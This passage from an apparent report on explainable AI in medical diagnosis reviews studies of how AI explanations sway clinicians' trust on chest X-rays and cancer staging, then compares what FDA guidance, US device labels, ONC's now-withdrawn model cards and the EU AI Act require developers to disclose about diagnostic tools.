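People who saw the rationale followed more of the AI's right answers, caught more of its wrong ones, and were more accurate than the AI alone. This is probably because they could see the whole argument. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, and a faulty step shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.

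Medical explanations are seldom like that. In the earlier case of the collapsed lung segment, a doctor could confirm that the dense patch was there, and the diagnosis would still be wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, with one of three types of explanation or none. Explanations improved performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, participants were more likely to agree with the AI. Inaccurate explanations of correct advice also harmed performance. More accurate explanations alone will therefore not protect doctors from wrong diagnoses.

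An explanation may not help clinicians even when it reveals that the AI's reasoning is bad. Michigan Engineering describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately biased the models, and the explanations highlighted the irrelevant features the models used, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and showing them the explanations did not restore it.

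### Explaining the doubt instead of the diagnosis

Nearly all of these explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer. A tool could instead explain why it is unsure, or state how far its explanations hold. For the 70-year-old man with lung fibrosis, the invented tool might show any of these:

| What the text explains | Example (invented tool) |
|---|---|
| The output | "Pneumonia: dense patch, right lower lobe" |
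| The uncertainty | "60%: the patch could be an infection or an old scar. An earlier X-ray would help to tell." |
| The explanation's scope | "The marked area matched radiologists' outlines in 120 of 200 pneumonias. Not tested in patients with fibrosis." |

The text about the output supports only pneumonia, so a doctor who finds it convincing will lean towards that diagnosis. She learns of a competing diagnosis, and how to decide between the two, from the text about uncertainty.

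Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats uncertainty as something to explain in its own right. One chapter develops written explanations of where the uncertainty in automated fact-checking comes from. A separate user study examines how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts. The thesis covers factual claims, so it can't show how a doctor would respond to an uncertain AI reading of an X-ray.

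Like the NIST principles, Sun distinguishes whether people understand an explanation from whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sun also considers whether the explanation helps people with their task. An explanation of uncertainty can misrepresent the model as easily as any other explanation. The invented tool might attribute its 60% figure to an old scar when the real cause is an enlarged heart. The developers could check for this with the hiding test they use for heat maps.

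Two radiology studies offer partial clues. Spitzer and colleagues' list gave reasons for and against several diagnoses, which is close to explaining uncertainty, and radiologists followed its errors most. "Care to Explain?", published by Prinster and colleagues in *Radiology* in 2024, compared local and global explanations of AI advice on chest X-rays. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary of the evidence, local explanations improved performance more than global ones. When the AI was unsure, experts benefited from explanations but non-experts did not. This suggests that emergency doctors may be less able than radiologists to use an explanation of a doubtful X-ray, even though they need more help with it.

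None of the trials described here tested an explanation that included a statement of its scope. The closest evidence is the survey in which extra background facts about a tool made no significant difference to US doctors' decisions, but those facts were about the tool rather than its explanations.

### Checking, learning and contesting

The best argument for explanations is that they let doctors check, learn from and challenge an output. The trials bear most directly on checking, and they weaken that part of the argument. Outside the logic questions, people given more persuasive reasons usually followed wrong advice at least as often as before. Explanations would probably help most where the doctor can verify both the reason and the step from it to the diagnosis. For example, if a tool warned that two drugs interact and cited the two prescriptions, the doctor could look up the interaction.

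In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten British radiologists judged how far lung cancers had spread, with advice from a simulated AI. Each radiologist read three cases, giving an initial judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation and then an explanation. They rated all three types of explanation as useful for confirming or challenging the AI, and said they would be more willing to adopt a system that had them. Yet only one judgement changed after an explanation. A consultant radiologist had prepared the explanations from real reports, so they were better than most software would produce. The study was too small to show that explanations don't affect decisions, but it does show that a high usefulness rating is poor evidence that they do.

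Whether explanations help doctors learn remains largely untested. The experiments by Khanna, Xu and Spitzer and their colleagues all measured decisions on cases for which participants had seen the AI's advice. A test of learning would afterwards give participants new cases without the AI. Explanations might improve decisions on those cases even if they make doctors slightly too trusting while they use the AI. A trainee who reads why a patch suggests infection may recognise the next one unaided, but she would also learn the tool's mistakes this way.

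The strongest argument for showing an explanation is that it lets people contest the output, because this argument doesn't depend on average accuracy. A doctor who sees only "60%" has nothing specific to dispute, but one who also reads "dense patch, right lower lobe" can reply that the patch was there last year. The same holds for the patient in Holm's example, who is deciding about breast surgery. But doctors and patients can contest the tool's output only if the stated reason contributed to it. In the dermatology study, one model wrote the rationales for another model's predictions, so a doctor could refute every sentence of such a rationale without addressing what the prediction was based on.

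## What regulators require to be stated

US and EU rules require many developers to describe the patients, data and tests behind a diagnostic tool, but none of the main rules requires them to show how likely the tool's output is to be right for a particular patient. Which rule applies depends first on whether the law treats the software as a medical device.

### Which software is a device in the United States

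The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose or treat disease, but a law of 2016 exempts some decision support. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
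- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The hypothetical pneumonia tool fails the first condition because it reads X-rays, and no heat map or written rationale can change that. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, gives dozens of examples. These are the most relevant to a tool of this kind:

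| Software | Status | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Detects disease on an X-ray | Device | It analyses an image |
| Lists possible diagnoses for an abnormality on a scan | Device | It analyses an image, even though it offers several options |
| Drafts a report with a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | A radiologist read the image, and a clinician finalises the text |
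| Lists tests and treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia, following guidelines | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | It offers options from accepted sources |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis | Device | The decision is urgent, and the alarm directs staff to act |

The language model that the developers added to the hypothetical tool would also be a device, because it analyzes the X-ray as well as the notes. A version that used only symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values might fall outside device rules, depending on how urgent the decision was.

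Hospitals started using the Epic Sepsis Model without any regulatory review, although it does much the same job as the alarm in the FDA's sepsis example. According to Nonalgorithmic, many decision-support tools inside health records still fall outside device review. A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has examined an alert just because it appears in the record system.

### What the FDA recommends for software that is not a device

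Most of the guidance on what to state concerns the fourth condition, that the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Suppose the developers of the invented pneumonia tool also sell a text-only tool to family doctors. It compares a patient's details with a guideline and lists tests and treatments. Following the FDA's recommendations, they might state this:

| What the FDA recommends stating | Example (invented text-only tool) |
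|---|---|
| Purpose, user and patients | "For family doctors seeing adults with a new cough. Not for emergencies." |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | "Needs temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level, all measured today." |
| Method and data, in plain language | "Follows the national guideline. We checked it on 800 adults at six clinics, 30 of whom had lung fibrosis." |
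| Validation results and weak or untested groups | "Its first option matched a specialist's choice in 700 of 800 patients (88%; 95% interval 85–90%). Not tested in pregnancy." |
| What is known and unknown about this patient | "Oxygen level is missing. The recorded temperature of 73 °C can't be right." |

The first four rows amount to a scope statement. The FDA is right that its purpose is to let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients and how the software might perform on them. Only the last row changes from patient to patient. It resembles the rules that make software withhold an answer when a patient's age is missing, except that the doctor sees what is missing and decides what to do.

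The FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, as clinicians in the Dutch interviews wanted. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users understand the result.

Two of its examples show how much detail it calls for. The first is software that reads a patient's record after a mammogram and suggests follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and described the intended user and patients. Despite the large training set, the software fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, which mattered most, or how the training cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity.

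The second example, which passes, is software that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily steps. It compares the patient's steps with those of similar people and points out limitations, such as days with no data or large swings from day to day. A doctor can tell from this that a low average might mean the disease is worsening or the patient wasn't wearing the step counter.

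The FDA doesn't ask for a numerical confidence level in the guidance or mention calibration. The closest it comes is suggesting that the known and unknown facts about a patient may help professionals assess the strengths and limits of a recommendation. A developer could therefore follow all of the guidance without showing a probability. That is reasonable for software that looks up a guideline, which may have no probability to show, but it leaves a gap for a machine-learning model, because a complete set of inputs doesn't make the model's output likely to be right. NIST's voluntary principles go further. Under the fourth, a system should operate only when its confidence is high enough.

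The FDA's guidance is not binding. "Should" means that the agency recommends something, and developers may take another approach if the professional can still review the basis for the software's output. If the professional can't, the software loses its exemption and becomes subject to device rules, but the developer isn't fined for the bad explanation.

### Being able to review the basis

The exemption applies only if the developer intends the software to let professionals review its reasoning and does not intend them to rely primarily on its advice. Neither condition measures what doctors actually do, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect that access to the reasoning will help them catch errors.

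The FDA argues that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to weigh other information, so it excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption. Urgency can therefore change the status of otherwise similar software. For example, a tool that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a care pathway can avoid enforcement of device rules, but one that does so for back pain after an accident cannot.

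The exclusion is sensible, but people can also over-rely on software when nothing is urgent, as the medical students did when they followed ChatGPT's wrong advice on written prescription cases. For non-urgent software, the most useful test would count how many wrong recommendations doctors follow after having the chance to review the basis for them.

### What a device's label has to contain

The guidance on exempt software doesn't set out the duties that apply to devices. For the invented X-ray tool, those come from the US device regulations, which are binding. It would probably fall under section 892.2090, which covers software that detects and characterises disease on medical images. That section requires the label to describe:

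- the patients for whom the device is intended;
- the intended user, the user's training and how to read images with the software;
- the inputs and outputs, and the compatible imaging equipment;
- situations in which the device may fail or perform below expectations, such as poor images or certain groups of patients;
- the test methods, the test data and the results, with an analysis by relevant factors such as disease stage and equipment.

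This is close to a full scope statement, and it is stricter than anything the FDA recommends for exempt software. The developers of the invented tool would have to list any X-ray machines they knew gave poor results. But the section sets no minimum number of patients for each group, so "fibrosis: 90%" based on ten cases of pneumonia could still appear on a label unless a reviewer objected.

The label doesn't have to include a confidence figure for each patient. A developer who shows one has to describe it as an output, but the section doesn't mention testing calibration. It does require developers to assess whether the software improves clinicians' reading of images. That is the right thing to assess, but developers don't have to report separately how often clinicians followed wrong outputs and how often they rejected right ones.

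In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends that labels describe the model's inputs and outputs, the data behind it, its performance in relevant groups and its known limitations, and it includes an example model card. It also recommends confidence intervals for test results. These show how precisely the developers measured the tool's average performance, not how certain its output is for a particular patient. The guidance was a draft issued for comment, so developers should check whether a final version has replaced it before relying on its wording.

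FDA authorisation has become common, but it seldom means that a trial has shown a benefit to patients. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year. Randomised trials supported fewer than 2%.

### The rise and fall of the US model card

A separate set of rules covers predictive tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification scheme for record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law firm Mintz.

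Since 2012, ONC has required certified software to show the sources behind its decision support (Federal Register, 2025). A citation is enough when the advice comes from a published guideline, but it gives little information about a model trained on patient records. A later ONC rule, HTI-1, was a response to the spread of such models, according to the California Attorney General's letter (2026) about the plan to drop model cards.

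Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required developers to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic lists the main subjects as who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for monitoring it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, adds uses outside the tool's scope and whether the tool draws on demographic or social data. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the tool's risks. Neither source lists a confidence figure for the individual patient among the subjects to be disclosed.

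The fact sheet also says that developers had to make the information available to users, but could display a plain-language description directly, place it behind further clicks or link to it. A doctor might therefore not see the description unless she looked for it.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the requirement as part of a larger cut, HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 and revised seven. ONC still revised the decision-support criterion as planned, which ends the model cards. Pennic adds that developers also no longer have to manage a predictive tool's risks or keep its disclosures up to date.

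The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the date for the model cards, which developers of certified software still have to provide until then.

### Who was reading the cards?

The stated general aims of ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), are to reduce the burden on developers and lower barriers to entry, so that hospitals and doctors have more products to choose from. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for dropping the cards in particular: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. When ONC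 proposed the rule, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith.

The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, including savings from cuts unrelated to AI. That figure doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These teams could read a card before buying a tool and later compare the vendor's claims with the results.

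That objection is stronger than the office's first reason. A doctor seeing a patient needs one relevant limit on the screen, so she understandably doesn't open a document with 31 entries. But a safety officer needs the whole document to decide what that limit should be. Low use by doctors is a good reason to improve the displays, but it is weak evidence about whether the hospital needs the record.

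The argument that the FDA can take over also has a gap. It works for the hypothetical X-ray tool, which is a device with a binding label, but not for tools in the record that the FDA doesn't review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the only minimum federal requirement left for those tools is the rule against discrimination.

Hospitals can use contracts to replace much of what they lose. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 facts in the purchase agreement and again with each update, to monitor performance themselves, and to record how often staff overrule the tool. A large hospital can probably insist on these disclosures, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Hospitals should add two items that the model-card rule never covered: how closely stated confidence matches actual outcomes, and the number of patients tested in each group.

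Nonalgorithmic supports keeping records with evidence from a Medicare insurance pilot in Texas, where AI approved 62% of treatment requests and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Insurance decisions differ from diagnoses, and vendors in the pilot earned part of their pay from savings on denials. But without a record of reversals, nobody would have known how often human review changed the decision. For a diagnostic tool, the hospital would also need to record the final diagnosis to tell whether an override was right.

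### The EU AI Act

EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally requires an independent body to assess software before sale if the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is in a device that needs such an assessment. The invented X-ray tool would be high-risk, and the text-only tool probably would be too if it used AI.

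Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger health. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people, the required input data, and relevant facts about the training and test data. For the invented tool, good instructions would therefore include the count for patients with lung fibrosis and a warning about untested X-ray machines.

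Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires less on explanations than its reputation suggests. The instructions must describe any technical means the system has of helping to explain its output, and give users the information they need to interpret that output. The article doesn't require a heat map or a reason for each diagnosis, and it sets no test of whether an explanation reflects the model. It also doesn't require a confidence figure for each patient; "accuracy" here means the system's performance across a test set.

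Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The developer has to design it so that they can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

This list covers over-reliance but not under-reliance, which was the bigger problem in the large study of dermatologists. Making doctors aware of over-reliance may not be enough to prevent it, since doctors trained in AI literacy still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions were flawed. A developer could provide a warning about automation bias and an override button without changing how doctors respond to a wrong output. Testing the display with doctors would give much better evidence that they can oversee the system.

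Hospitals also have duties under Article 26, which requires them to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the instructions exclude children, a hospital that uses the tool on a five-year-old's X-ray violates those instructions. Patients gain less, because the Article 86 right to an explanation of certain decisions applies to a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes the triage of emergency patients but not diagnostic devices in general.

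The 2024 text of the Act applies the high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as 2 August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, so that most of these duties would apply to manufacturers only through device law. A guide based on the 2024 version may give the wrong date or legal route, so developers should work from the current consolidated text.

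### What each regime requires

| Regime | Scope | Confidence for this patient | Explanation | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance for software that is not a device (recommendations only) | Patients, users, inputs, data and untested groups | None; only missing or unexpected inputs | The basis for each recommendation, in plain language | The developer; the FDA can step in if it considers the software a device |
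| US label for software that detects disease on images | Patients, equipment, test results and situations in which it may fail | None | Inputs and outputs, but no reasons for each output | The FDA, before sale |
| US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | Intended and out-of-scope uses, data, validation and limits | None | Facts about the tool, but no reasons for each output | Certification bodies that ONC authorises |
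| US predictive tools in health records after that date, if the FDA does not review them | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the contract requires | The hospital |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance by group | None; only accuracy across a test set | Any built-in ability to explain outputs, and help with interpreting them | An independent body before sale; the hospital oversees use |
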